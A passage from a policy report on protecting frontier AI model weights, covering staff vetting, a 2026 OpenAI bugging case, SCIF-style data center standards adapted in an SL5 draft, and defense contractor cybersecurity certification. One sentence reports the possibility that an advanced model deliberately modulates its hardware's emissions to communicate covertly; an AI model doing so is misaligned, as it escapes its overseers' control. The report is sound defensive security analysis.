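The chemical rules had a simpler check, which required operators of high-risk sites to screen people with access against the government's terrorist watchlist. Mitch and colleagues report that this identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who were seeking access to chemical facilities. A suspected link does not prove that someone planned an attack, but a company could not have found these people by itself because it cannot search the watchlist. An AI developer would likewise be unable to find out by itself whether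 an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service.

### Who has access to the weights?

Under the select agent rules, people count as having access to an agent if they possess it or are able to get it. Someone with a key to the freezer therefore needs approval even if they never open it. Cleaners and repair workers can enter without approval, but an approved person must escort them continuously.

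A rule for weights should use the same broad test. It should cover researchers who read the file, administrators who could grant themselves permission to read it, holders of the encryption keys, engineers who can change the software on servers that hold the weights, and technicians who can remove hardware, including contractors and cloud providers' staff in any of these positions. It should not cover customers who only send questions to the model. An AI agent running under an employee's login has that employee's access, but no background check applies to it, so the developer has to limit what the agent can do.

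Suppose a developer has 40 researchers who work directly with the weights, 60 administrators, 100 engineers who can change the relevant software and 150 data center technicians (invented numbers). The broad test covers all 350 people, almost nine times as many as the researchers alone. If the developer encrypts the weights so that technicians cannot use anything they remove, and requires a second person to approve every software change, perhaps 100 people can still reach the weights alone. Reducing access this way protects the weights from people whom vetting would have missed, and leaves fewer people to vet.

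### Looking for spies instead of terrorists

Several of the restricted-person categories would do little against espionage. A dishonourable discharge or an old drug conviction is weak evidence that someone would sell weights to a foreign government. The state-sponsor category is also a poor fit, because the terrorism list has never included China or Russia. A foreign intelligence service that plants or recruits an employee will probably choose someone with a clean record.

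The existing power to refuse a suspected agent of a foreign power is much more relevant to weights. A regulator could make refusal automatic if a federal agency has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and give the person a right to appeal to someone cleared to see the evidence. Convictions for espionage, hacking, export violations or theft of trade secrets should also count heavily against an applicant.

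Most other signs of risk are ambiguous. Many engineers have relatives abroad, and many have talked to a foreign company about a job. A fairer and more useful rule would require people to disclose certain ties, such as payments from a foreign government or work for another company, and disqualify those who knowingly hide them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes charges against a Google engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China. A disclosure rule gives an employer grounds to act on a secret job before it can prove theft.

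Developers should also not treat suitability assessments as automatic pass-or-fail tests. Suppose one of the 350 people with access is a spy, and an assessment flags 80% of spies and 5% of honest employees. It would flag about 17 honest people and usually the spy, so on average only about one in 23 flagged people would be a spy. Firing everyone flagged would be unjust, and the developer would lose valuable staff. It would do much less damage to ask more questions about the people flagged, and to require a second person for any work they do with the weights until those questions are answered.

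### Non-citizens and employment law

The simplest policy for non-citizens is to exclude them, as security clearances mostly do. The case for exclusion is serious, because investigators may find it hard to verify someone's life abroad, and a hostile government can threaten relatives who still live there. But Mitch and colleagues warn that AI research relies heavily on foreign-born researchers, so excluding them could slow American developers and push some of their best people towards competitors.

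Citizenship is also a crude indicator of loyalty. In 2019, US prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees, one of them a US citizen, of acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia by passing on information about users (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). The select agent rules take another approach and allow most non-citizens who are lawfully in the country to work even with anthrax. For weights, the government could assess each person individually and give those whose history it cannot verify only supervised access.

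Employment law would limit a developer that adopted strict vetting on its own. Federal law forbids discrimination by national origin and, in most cases, stops employers from preferring citizens to refugees or recent permanent residents. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly misusing export rules to avoid hiring refugees and people with asylum, though the department dropped the case in 2025. California, where several leading developers are based, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. Federal law also stops most private employers from using lie detectors.

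Several of these laws make exceptions for checks that the government requires. An employer can limit a job to citizens if a federal law, regulation or executive order requires it, and California relaxes its limits on criminal background checks where federal law requires them. A government baseline would therefore give developers legal protection that they lack when they vet staff voluntarily. Congress should write the exceptions narrowly, so that a company cannot cite security to screen staff who have no access to the weights.

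### Who should do the checking?

Mitch and colleagues outline three ways for the government to help. It could sponsor full clearances for people in sensitive jobs, even if their company has no federal contract. It could run a tailored background investigation without granting a clearance, for example to look for ties to foreign intelligence, and let the company decide what to do with the findings. Or it could check names submitted by developers against security databases and return a pass or fail.

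Tailored investigations would best suit the small group who can reach the weights on their own, because they can include non-citizens and focus on espionage. However, they would need new legal authority, and DCSA, the agency that would probably carry them out, already has a backlog of clearance cases. Name screening is much cheaper and could cover all 350 people in the example. If the screening result is only a "fail", the developer can't tell a serious threat from a mistaken identity, so the person screened needs a quick way to correct the record.

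All three options share information about employees with the government, which raises privacy concerns. A law should limit what the government collects and how long it keeps the information, and forbid using the results for other purposes, such as punishing employees for their political views. The developer would still need its own suitability program, because a government database will not show that an engineer has started copying files at night.

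### The OpenAI arrest

A recent criminal case is a rough test of these checks. On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on a charge of secretly recording conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found a recorder behind a television on September 30. The company said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

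He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). The judge who ordered his release on bond in November said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Prosecutors have since asked the court to return him to custody (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

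The table assumes, only for the sake of the comparison, that the prosecutors' account is accurate.

| Check | Can a non-citizen pass? | What it might have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| FBI check for restricted persons | Usually, if lawfully present | Probably nothing; no public allegation puts him in a fixed category before his arrest, and Saudi Arabia is not on the terrorism list |
| Pass-fail name screening | Yes | Nothing, unless an agency already had concerns about him |
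| Tailored background investigation | Yes | Possibly the royal contact, if it began before the investigation and he disclosed it or an agency knew of it |
| Personnel clearance | Normally no | It would have excluded him for his citizenship, whatever his intentions |
| Suitability assessment with continuing monitoring | Yes | The recruitment attempts, if he reported them, and his behaviour at work |

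The engineer suspected of spying on OpenAI might have had a reassuring record before he joined. A photo caption in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) gives his previous employer as Meta. The more useful warning signs came later. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and "leadership and exec" locations. Cameras also showed him several times near the conference room, which he had no authority to enter. Each of these signs could be innocent, and a developer would have to connect them within days to stop someone from planting a device.

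A vetting rule limited to people with access to weights might not have covered him. He worked on the product team, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A regulator could extend full vetting to everyone in the building, but that would mean investigating thousands of people to protect a few rooms. It would be cheaper to lock those rooms, record who enters and search for devices before sensitive meetings.

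## Building the rooms: SCIF standards and AI data centers

US intelligence agencies have a building standard for places where people handle secrets, which covers locks, walls, phones and hidden recorders. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, in 2010. The directive applies to intelligence that only people approved for a particular subject may see. Anyone who stores, processes or discusses it must do so in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) that an official has accredited.

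At first, agencies could keep using older SCIFs under the rules in force at their last accreditation. In January 2025 the Director ordered every SCIF in the United States to meet the directive's requirements, according to the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group. AI developers are building data centers before any baseline exists and will want a similar exemption for existing buildings. A regulator should decide at the start when that exemption ends.

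### From sponsor to accreditation

A company needs a government sponsor, which usually means a contract, before it can build a SCIF, according to *An overview of what’s required for the construction of a Sensitive Compartmented*, a guide from the specialist builder Adamo Security.

The sponsoring agency's accrediting official follows the project from start to finish. Under ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the official must approve the concept, the final design and a construction security plan before building starts. A site security manager writes the plan, including who may enter the site and how the builders protect the drawings. The manager also inspects the work and must report any departure from the plan within three business days.

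US companies must design and build a SCIF, using citizens, permanent residents or certain refugees. If any of the workers are not citizens, the accrediting official must arrange extra safeguards. One reason is that a worker could hide a microphone in a wall during construction. Abroad, where the risk is greater, specially trained technicians watch uncleared builders to stop them from planting listening devices.

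When the builders finish, the official reviews the records and test results and accredits the room for particular uses. Other intelligence agencies must then accept the room unless it has a waiver. An agency needs a waiver even to exceed the standard, and each waiver requires a documented reason and approval from a different official.

Neither the directive nor the 2010 standard sets a budget or a construction time. ODNI warns, however, that adding radio shielding to a finished building costs significantly more than including it from the start.

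### Walls, alarms and phones

The detailed figures come from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Some depend on whether the occupants lock their material in approved safes (closed storage) or can leave it out when they go home (open storage).

| Feature | Main requirement inside the United States |
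|---|---|
| Standard wall | Three layers of ⅝-inch wallboard on studs, sealed and finished from true floor to true ceiling |
| Wall for open storage with no other security around the room | The same, plus steel mesh or half-inch plywood |
| Main door | Only one, of solid wood or steel, with an approved combination lock |
| Windows | As few as possible; none that open; alarms on any within 18 feet of the ground |
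| Ducts larger than 96 square inches | Half-inch steel bars six inches apart, or a grille, unless the duct is under six inches in one dimension |
| Sound | Loud speech inside is faint and unintelligible outside (a rating of 45); a stricter rating of 50 for rooms with amplified speech |
| Automated entry | Two of three checks (badge, PIN, biometric), admitting no more than one unauthorised person in 10,000 |
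| Alarms | Motion sensors, switches on the doors, 24 hours of backup power and tests every six months |
| Response to an alarm | Within 15 minutes for closed storage; within 5 for open storage, or 15 if the room has another layer of security around it |

Electronic equipment also leaks information through radio waves and through signals that travel along power lines and pipes. The government calls the study and control of these leaks TEMPEST. Air Force guidance published by the Whole Building Design Guide also includes sound and vibration, since software on a phone can use its motion sensor to work out what someone nearby is typing. Remedies include shielding, filters on cables, and distance between wires carrying secret traffic and those carrying ordinary traffic. A TEMPEST specialist reviews each SCIF's plans and recommends what it needs, so not every SCIF is a shielded metal enclosure.

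The ban on personal devices in SCIFs has exceptions. Nobody may use a personal device to process the protected intelligence, and personal devices may not enter SCIFs abroad. Inside the United States, however, the accrediting official may admit a device if its risk is low, as with a calculator or a receive-only radio. Smartphones count as high-risk. The official may admit one that the government or a contractor owns, but only for official business and after measures have reduced the risk to low.

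### Which attackers a SCIF stops

These measures guard against burglary, entry by spies who leave no trace, eavesdropping, planted devices and the interception of stray signals. Three layers of wallboard make it hard to get in without leaving visible damage. They would delay a determined burglar only briefly, but the alarm brings guards while the burglar is still working.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says its soundproofing rules for SCIFs protect against accidental overhearing but not against deliberate interception with technical equipment. A spy who attaches a sensitive microphone to the outside of the wall might still hear a conversation that a passer-by could not.

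A SCIF offers much less protection against hackers and insiders. The Center warns that its rules for phones and cables may not satisfy the separate requirements for information systems. A hacker can break in through an approved cable without entering the room. People are allowed inside because they hold personnel clearances, and the room does little to stop them from misusing that access.

Soundproof walls would not have stopped the recorder at OpenAI, but two-factor entry and a ban on recording devices might have.

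### Adapting the directive to model weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt Directive 705 to AI. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes developers' security staff, former officials and data center operators. The March 2026 text is a preliminary draft, and the June version keeps the same facility rules. Its threat model is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

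The draft divides a developer's buildings into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network connection to the protected models must be in a Red Zone, which follows the applicable parts of Directive 705. Everything else is a Black Zone. The computers that read the weights directly go into Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks inside the Red Zones. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, run only software that the developer has tested and signed, and have a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. Encrypted lines can link Red Zones in different cities, but nothing connects to an outside network.

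Which parts of Directive 705 apply depends on what the developer is protecting. Soundproofing adds little against the theft of model weights, because an eavesdropper can't get several terabytes of data from a conversation. It matters much more if the developer also wants to protect its research, because an employee can explain a new training method in a few sentences.

The draft is stricter than SCIF rules in several places. It requires a vestibule with interlocking doors at every entrance, and at least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times. It also requires physical protection for cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. SCIF rules require that protection only for unencrypted traffic.

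The big exception is accreditation, which the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would grant. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably provides much less. ODNI does not let even a government accrediting official grant a waiver alone, whereas a company's security chief, to refuse accreditation, would have to delay an employer that may be rushing to train its next model. Under a federal baseline, a government official could accredit the buildings without classifying anything inside them.

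### A room for forty researchers

Suppose 40 researchers work on a model from an office in San Francisco, while the weights stay in a data center in another state. The closest match to that office in the SCIF rules is a secure working area, where people may handle protected information but not store it. Such an area needs the standard wall, an alarm, controlled entry and guards who can arrive within 15 minutes.

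All of this works at the scale of an ordinary office. A developer could already follow the technical specifications, although it could not call the result a SCIF without a government sponsor. Staff would leave their phones outside and use wired terminals. The SL5 draft also bans cameras, microphones and conferencing equipment from Red Zones, so staff would have to give up video calls. Researchers who work from home would have to come in.

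The cable to the data center is harder to protect. A developer can run a hardened, alarmed pipe between neighbouring buildings, but not across several states. For long distances the draft relies on two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even that would stop a leading nation-state.

SCIF construction also doesn't restrict what an authorised researcher types. Someone who can copy files at a terminal can do so however thick the walls are, so the developer has to limit what the terminals can do. SCIF construction suits this room well, but it is only part of the protection the room needs.

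### A training data center of 300 megawatts

A large data center resembles a SCIF in that it needs no windows and has few people inside for its size. The rules already allow a whole building to be a SCIF, with entry control at its outer perimeter. Server halls where nobody discusses secrets don't need soundproofing.

The servers hold the weights in memory around the clock, so staff can't lock the weights in safes at night. Under SCIF standards, this makes the building open storage, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. A fence with controlled gates counts as another layer of security and can extend the limit to 15 minutes. A burglar could remove many drives in that time, so the developer should encrypt the drives and keep the keys elsewhere.

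An AI data center needs far more cooling than an ordinary SCIF, because nearly all the electricity that goes into it comes out as heat. Removing 300 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes more than seven tonnes of water per second. The SCIF rules call for keeping openings in the perimeter to a minimum, and metal pipes may need a non-conducting section so that they don't carry signals out. The rules don't forbid large pipes, but their typical drawings show a duct that might supply an office.

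The cooling system also has its own computers, which the operator or a supplier may monitor remotely. Directive 705's paperwork must list these connections and the measures that protect them. The connected equipment in a SCIF might be a thermostat, but in a data center it could be a network of pumps and valves that a saboteur could use to stop a training run.

Shielding is also difficult at this scale. The SL5 draft calls for shielded racks around the machines that process protected models, with 100 decibels of attenuation, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. If each rack drew 150 kilowatts, a figure assumed here for illustration, a 300-megawatt site would have 2,000 racks. Power, data and cooling would have to pass through the shield of each one without letting signals out.

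Suppose a spy outside the building can recover 1,000 bits a second from stray signals. Recovering 4 terabytes of weights would take about 1,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. A developer that can't shield every rack should therefore start with the equipment that handles keys. This calculation covers only accidental leaks, and Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate, perhaps much faster. They also leave open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding.

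Repairs would be a constant burden. If each rack holds 72 AI chips and one chip in 200 needs hands-on work each month, technicians make about 24 repairs a day. Under the draft, a technician without the top level of vetting needs a continuous escort who has it.

Many developers rent space from cloud companies, which also conflicts with SCIF rules. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of a building may not pass through a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves safeguards. In a shared data center, other tenants may depend on the same power, cooling and fire suppression systems, which the landlord's staff maintain. The SL5 draft does not yet include a solution for shared infrastructure. A regulator's simplest option for the most dangerous models would be to require a separate building with its own utilities.

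Directive 705 controls who builds the walls, but no room standard can make up for a chip that a spy has tampered with at the factory. Chips are also vulnerable to an intruder who reaches them. According to Thiergart and colleagues, chip makers' commercial security designs leave physical attacks out of scope, and new protections have to be added before a chip's design is final. Until chips with those protections are available, data centers must rely more on walls and guards.

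Ordinary data center standards don't fill these gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's review, finds that they rarely recommend enough control of emissions outside classified settings. A federal standard may be coming. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a draft NIST analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centers. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop that summer included talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

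### Sites that serve the public

A model with millions of users has to receive their questions and send back answers, so its weights can't be on a network with no outside connection. RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception for serving customers, but the SL5 draft does not, and its network contains no systems that the public can reach. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. They may turn out to be right, but the draft leaves today's commercial models without a facility standard at this level.

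Serving a model to the public also puts copies of its weights at more sites. If each of 20 sites has an independent 1% chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. Improving security at 19 of the sites would do little good if thieves could identify the one that was not improved.

Some AI data centers may be abroad, where the SCIF rules are much stricter. Every SCIF outside the United States needs at least one extra layer of security around it. In countries with a high threat of technical spying, agencies are supposed to avoid open storage unless the agency head certifies that a mission requires it. Even in safer countries, open storage requires cleared Americans on site around the clock. Running servers are a form of open storage, so a developer under these rules would struggle to serve its best model from many foreign data centers.

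The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data adapts better to public sites than the rest of the draft does. Text takes up far less space than weights. Suppose a site sends its users 4 megabytes of text a second, roughly a million tokens, and the hardware allows no more. A thief who took over the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to extract 4 terabytes, and every user would notice. A thief who took 1% of the connection might escape notice but would need more than three years. The limit works even if nobody detects the intruder, which is valuable because the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that normal monitoring tools can cope with the volume of data in AI systems.

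If 20 sites hold the same file, however, a thief could take a different twentieth from each and finish in about two months, so the developer has to set the limit for all its sites combined. Images and video would weaken the limit further because they need far more capacity than text.

A developer could reduce these risks by serving its most dangerous released model from a few well-protected buildings. Users farther away would wait slightly longer for each answer, but most would hardly notice this in a chat.

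### Building before anyone knows it is needed

The case for SCIF-like protection is strongest for models that a leading state would try hard to steal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to make that level of security (SL5) achievable. In the version on the Institute for Progress website, the White House would coordinate the effort over two to three years, and facilities would be one of five areas of work. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A data center takes longer than that to build, so much of the construction has to come before the decision.

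Isolation under the SL5 draft would slow research. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because every program must first be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives. The rules would also delay some safety work, since researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights and would face the same restrictions.

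Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by allowing quick experiments elsewhere in the isolated network, including experiments that AI models write and run. This should help people who can work with smaller models or without the weights, but it would help much less with problems that appear only in the largest model.

A developer that builds protection into a new data center may spend heavily on something it never uses, but this can still cost less on average than waiting. Suppose the necessary construction costs $200 million if included from the start and $1 billion if added later (invented figures). Building it in is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 20%. The threshold would be lower if the estimate also counted the training time lost during later construction.

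Not every part is worth building early, though. Racks and shielding designed for one generation of chips may not fit the next. But land for a fence, separate cooling loops, protected cable routes and a building that no other company shares will still be useful after the chips change, and they are the hardest things to add to a running data center.

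## Setting and scoring network security: the defense contractor certification

Many defense contractors never handle classified information but keep drawings, test results and other government data that a rival military would want. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets rules for the networks that hold this data and, at its middle level, scores each contractor out of 110. In July 2026 the Defense Department suspended a rule that would have required many contractors to prove their scores to an outside assessor. Anyone drafting rules for AI developers can learn from the scoring method and from the reasons for the suspension.

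### Three levels

A contractor's level depends on the information it handles. Federal contract information is unpublished information that the government supplies, or that a contractor produces for it, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a narrower category for which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits special handling. Technical data about a missile part might be CUI. A company below the level a contract requires cannot win it.

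| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the original plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic measures | The contractor, every year | Self-assessment in force |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or, for most CUI, an accredited private firm, every three years | Self-assessment, with some government checks |
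| 3 | CUI in the department's most sensitive programs | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | A private firm for the 110, then a government team for the 24, every three years | The department is not requiring it |

Level 1 covers basic precautions, such as limiting who can log in, running virus protection and escorting visitors. The 110 requirements at Level 2 also include logging what users do, scanning for vulnerabilities and planning for break-ins. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to counter advanced persistent threats, which contractors at lower levels are not specifically required to stop.

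The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, also requires contractors to affirm every year that they still comply. Level 2 status lasts three years but lapses if the contractor misses an annual affirmation. A false affirmation can bring liability under the False Claims Act.

### Why the department wanted outside assessors

The department had required contractors with CUI to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017, but it mostly relied on their own assurances that they did. In July 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently using the controls they had agreed to. The auditors found weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and unfixed known vulnerabilities. A company can easily check for such basic problems itself, so the contractors either had not looked or had not acted on what they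 found.

In January 2020, the department responded with the first version of CMMC, which had five levels and no self-assessment. It soon drew complaints about cost. According to GAO, the department announced it would suspend its pilot and start a new round of rulemaking. The second version, from November 2021, cut the levels to three and let some contractors assess themselves again.

The regulation creating the program took effect in December 2024 (Federal Register 2025), and the first contract requirements followed on November 10, 2025. Getting from the first version to a binding rule took almost six years, even though contractors were already required to have most of the controls. A government starting from nothing on AI security would probably be no faster using the same process.

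### Working out a Level 2 score

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it has not met. The largest deductions are for gaps that could let an attacker take over the network or steal controlled unclassified information (CUI). Partly implemented measures earn no credit, except for multifactor authentication and encryption. The possible deductions add up to 313, so a contractor that had written the compulsory security plan and done nothing else would score −203.

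A contractor needs at least 88 points, or 80% of the total, for conditional status. It can then win contracts but must close its remaining gaps within 180 days. It can defer all but five of the 1-point requirements, and those five include recording who enters the building. It cannot defer any 5-point requirement, and the only 3-point gap it can defer is encryption that works but lacks federal validation.

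Suppose an AI developer with a defense contract has these seven gaps:

| Gap | Points lost | Can it wait 180 days? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not scan for vulnerabilities | 5 | No |
| Administrators and remote users need a second login check, but other staff do not | 3 | No |
| The encryption works but lacks federal validation | 3 | Yes |
| Nobody keeps a record of who enters the building | 1 | No |
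| One employee can both make and approve sensitive changes | 1 | Yes |
| Staff have no training in recognising insider threats | 1 | Yes |
| The developer has never rehearsed its response to a break-in | 1 | Yes |

The deductions total 15, leaving a score of 95. That is above 88, but the developer still fails because three of its gaps must be closed before it can get conditional status. Closing them raises its score to 104 and makes it eligible. It then has 180 days to close the other four and reach 110, or the conditional status expires.

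The score alone can therefore mislead. A company with 22 deferrable 1-point gaps scores 88 and qualifies, while a company that meets every requirement except scanning for vulnerabilities scores 105 and does not qualify. Disqualifying the second company seems sensible, since an attacker needs only one serious hole.

The point values would need to change to protect model weights. Separating duties so that no employee can do serious damage alone, controlling where protected information can flow, and insider threat training are worth 1 point each, while approving wireless connections before use is worth 5. A developer that lacked the first three would score 107 and could have conditional status for six months, even though these measures are among the most useful for stopping an employee from stealing a model.

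### The July 2026 suspension

The department planned to introduce CMMC in stages. ISI's *CMMC 48 CFR Clears Regulatory Review* gives the dates: self-assessment from November 2025, assessment by private firms from November 2026 and government assessment at Level 3 from November 2027. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the private assessments, four months before they were due to become mandatory.

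The Defense Department gave cost as its main reason for suspending phase 2 of the certification requirements. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that third-party certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the estimated compliance cost for all small businesses together at over $7 billion. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens" in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The department wants more suppliers and feared that small ones would leave.

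There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, counted around 100 and quoted experts who thought the program needed thousands. If 30,000 contractors (an invented number) each needed an assessment every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete about 100 a year, or two a week. In March 2026 GAO had criticised the department for not documenting what it would do if private capacity fell short. Officials replied that leaders could issue waivers. GAO thought waivers would not fix the underlying problem and might undermine the program if they became common.

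The 110 requirements stayed in force. Program managers can still demand a self-assessment, and contractors still have to protect the information and report cyber incidents. Contractors therefore still have to pay for security, though the suspension spares them the cost of proving it to an outsider.

The department's internal summaries covered 997 responses to a request for comments, 509 of them from the defense industry. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's account of reporting by Federal News Network, respondents frequently mentioned the expense of software licences, specialised systems and documentation, as well as uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Most of these burdens come from rules that have applied for years. Some respondents also complained about the price of outside assessments, so the department's argument has some basis, but suspending the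 assessments removes only part of the burden.

Davies instead emphasised that more than half of the over 1,100 responses favoured the pause and some kind of reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can welcome relief from an assessment even if most of its spending goes on something else.

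The department now relies mainly on the method that failed in 2019, and there are already signs of problems. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted their accuracy. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, described a similar gap in two industry surveys. The surveys came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell compliance products and services, so they benefit when contractors worry. Still, contractors have little reason to claim falsely that their own scores may be wrong.

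### What the review produced

A task force set up with the suspension had 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", as quoted in McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) made the options public in late October. Some were modest, such as more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Others would take longer. The department could give credit for work done under other security frameworks, change the deadlines for closing gaps, or move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which NIST published in 2024. It could also restart private assessments for a narrower group of contractors.

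At the end of October, Hive Systems stressed that the department had approved none of this and had set no new date. The rollout remains in its first phase. *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026), a podcast from Summit 7, which sells CMMC services, predicted that new rules could not get through the process before the 2028 election. That may be too pessimistic, but the program's history gives little reason to expect a quick rewrite.

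Under the existing contract clause, each program office decides through November 9, 2028, whether a contract needs a CMMC level. From November 10, the clause applies whenever a contractor's systems will handle federal contract information or CUI, as Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* explains. This change does not determine who assesses contractors.

Some contractors are still pursuing certification despite the Phase 2 pause. Most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a CMMC assessment firm, were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. These respondents are probably keener on certification than the average contractor. Large contractors can also require their suppliers to be certified, whatever the department does.

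For frontier AI, the case for the suspension is much weaker. An assessment costing $593,800 would be less than 1% of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, and there are few enough frontier developers for assessors to handle. The argument does apply to a startup that trains an ordinary model just above a low compute threshold. Such a company could reasonably be allowed to assess itself, with outside assessors reserved for developers in the top tier.

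### Section 1513: a framework for AI that the department buys

Congress had already ordered the department to create a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires. The order is in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The department must, as far as feasible, build the framework as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

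The law covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department, so it includes cloud providers as well as AI developers. It also explicitly covers model weights, source code and training data, as well as the methods used to develop the model and the software used to test whether it is trustworthy.

This goes well beyond CMMC, which covers information that the government owns or that a contractor handles for it. If the department buys a commercial model, Section 1513 seems to reach the weights on the developer's own servers, because they are a component of something the department acquired. A developer might argue that the department had bought only the ability to send questions to the model. The final contract rules would have to settle this, and the answer would make a large difference.

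The section names several threats:

- theft or unintended exposure of AI systems and data
- tampering by an adversary
- risks in the supply chain, including counterfeit parts and poisoned training data
- risks to and from the workforce, including insiders.

The last item covers the Defense Department's workforce, but the law does not separately mention the developer's employees, who have far better access to the weights. The list is not exhaustive, so the department could add them.

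For the most capable systems, the law requires contractors to have security designed for highly capable attackers. The strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which the government uses for intelligence, military command or classified work. The department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing down AI development. A future official could use that clause to justify weak requirements, although any sensible regulator would consider those drawbacks anyway.

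Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework. It required only a progress update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The department does not have to publish the update, so outsiders may not learn how far the work has progressed. Less than a month after that deadline, the department suspended the CMMC assessments that it might have used to enforce the new rules. It must still write the framework, since the law lets it draw on NIST's standards and other schemes, but self-assessment would be a poor way to enforce protection on a par with that of national security systems.

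Like other contract rules, the framework would not bind a developer that sells nothing to the department, and it would probably not cover an unreleased model that is not for sale.

### Confidentiality is only part of the problem

If Congress avoided the question of ownership by passing a law that applied the 110 requirements to closed weights instead of CUI, most of them would transfer easily. A company needs to log access, patch its software and remove former employees' accounts whether it is protecting a missile drawing or a model. Weights are also easier to identify than CUI. Contractors complain that the department marks CUI inconsistently, whereas a developer knows which files contain its models.

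Tampering is a bigger difficulty, because NIST drew the 110 requirements from a broader catalogue of federal controls and left out those that did not directly serve confidentiality. For example, contractors must keep backup copies of CUI secret, but they don't have to keep a clean copy to restore after an attack, which an AI developer would badly need if its weights were altered.

Several of the controls also help against tampering. Contractors must approve and track changes to their systems, and restricting who can log in to a server makes its files harder to tamper with. Level 3 also requires contractors to verify important software with cryptographic signatures or a similar method. An AI developer could do the same for model weights by computing a short fingerprint of the file when training ends and checking it each time a server loads the model. If an intruder changed even one number,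 the fingerprint would no longer match.

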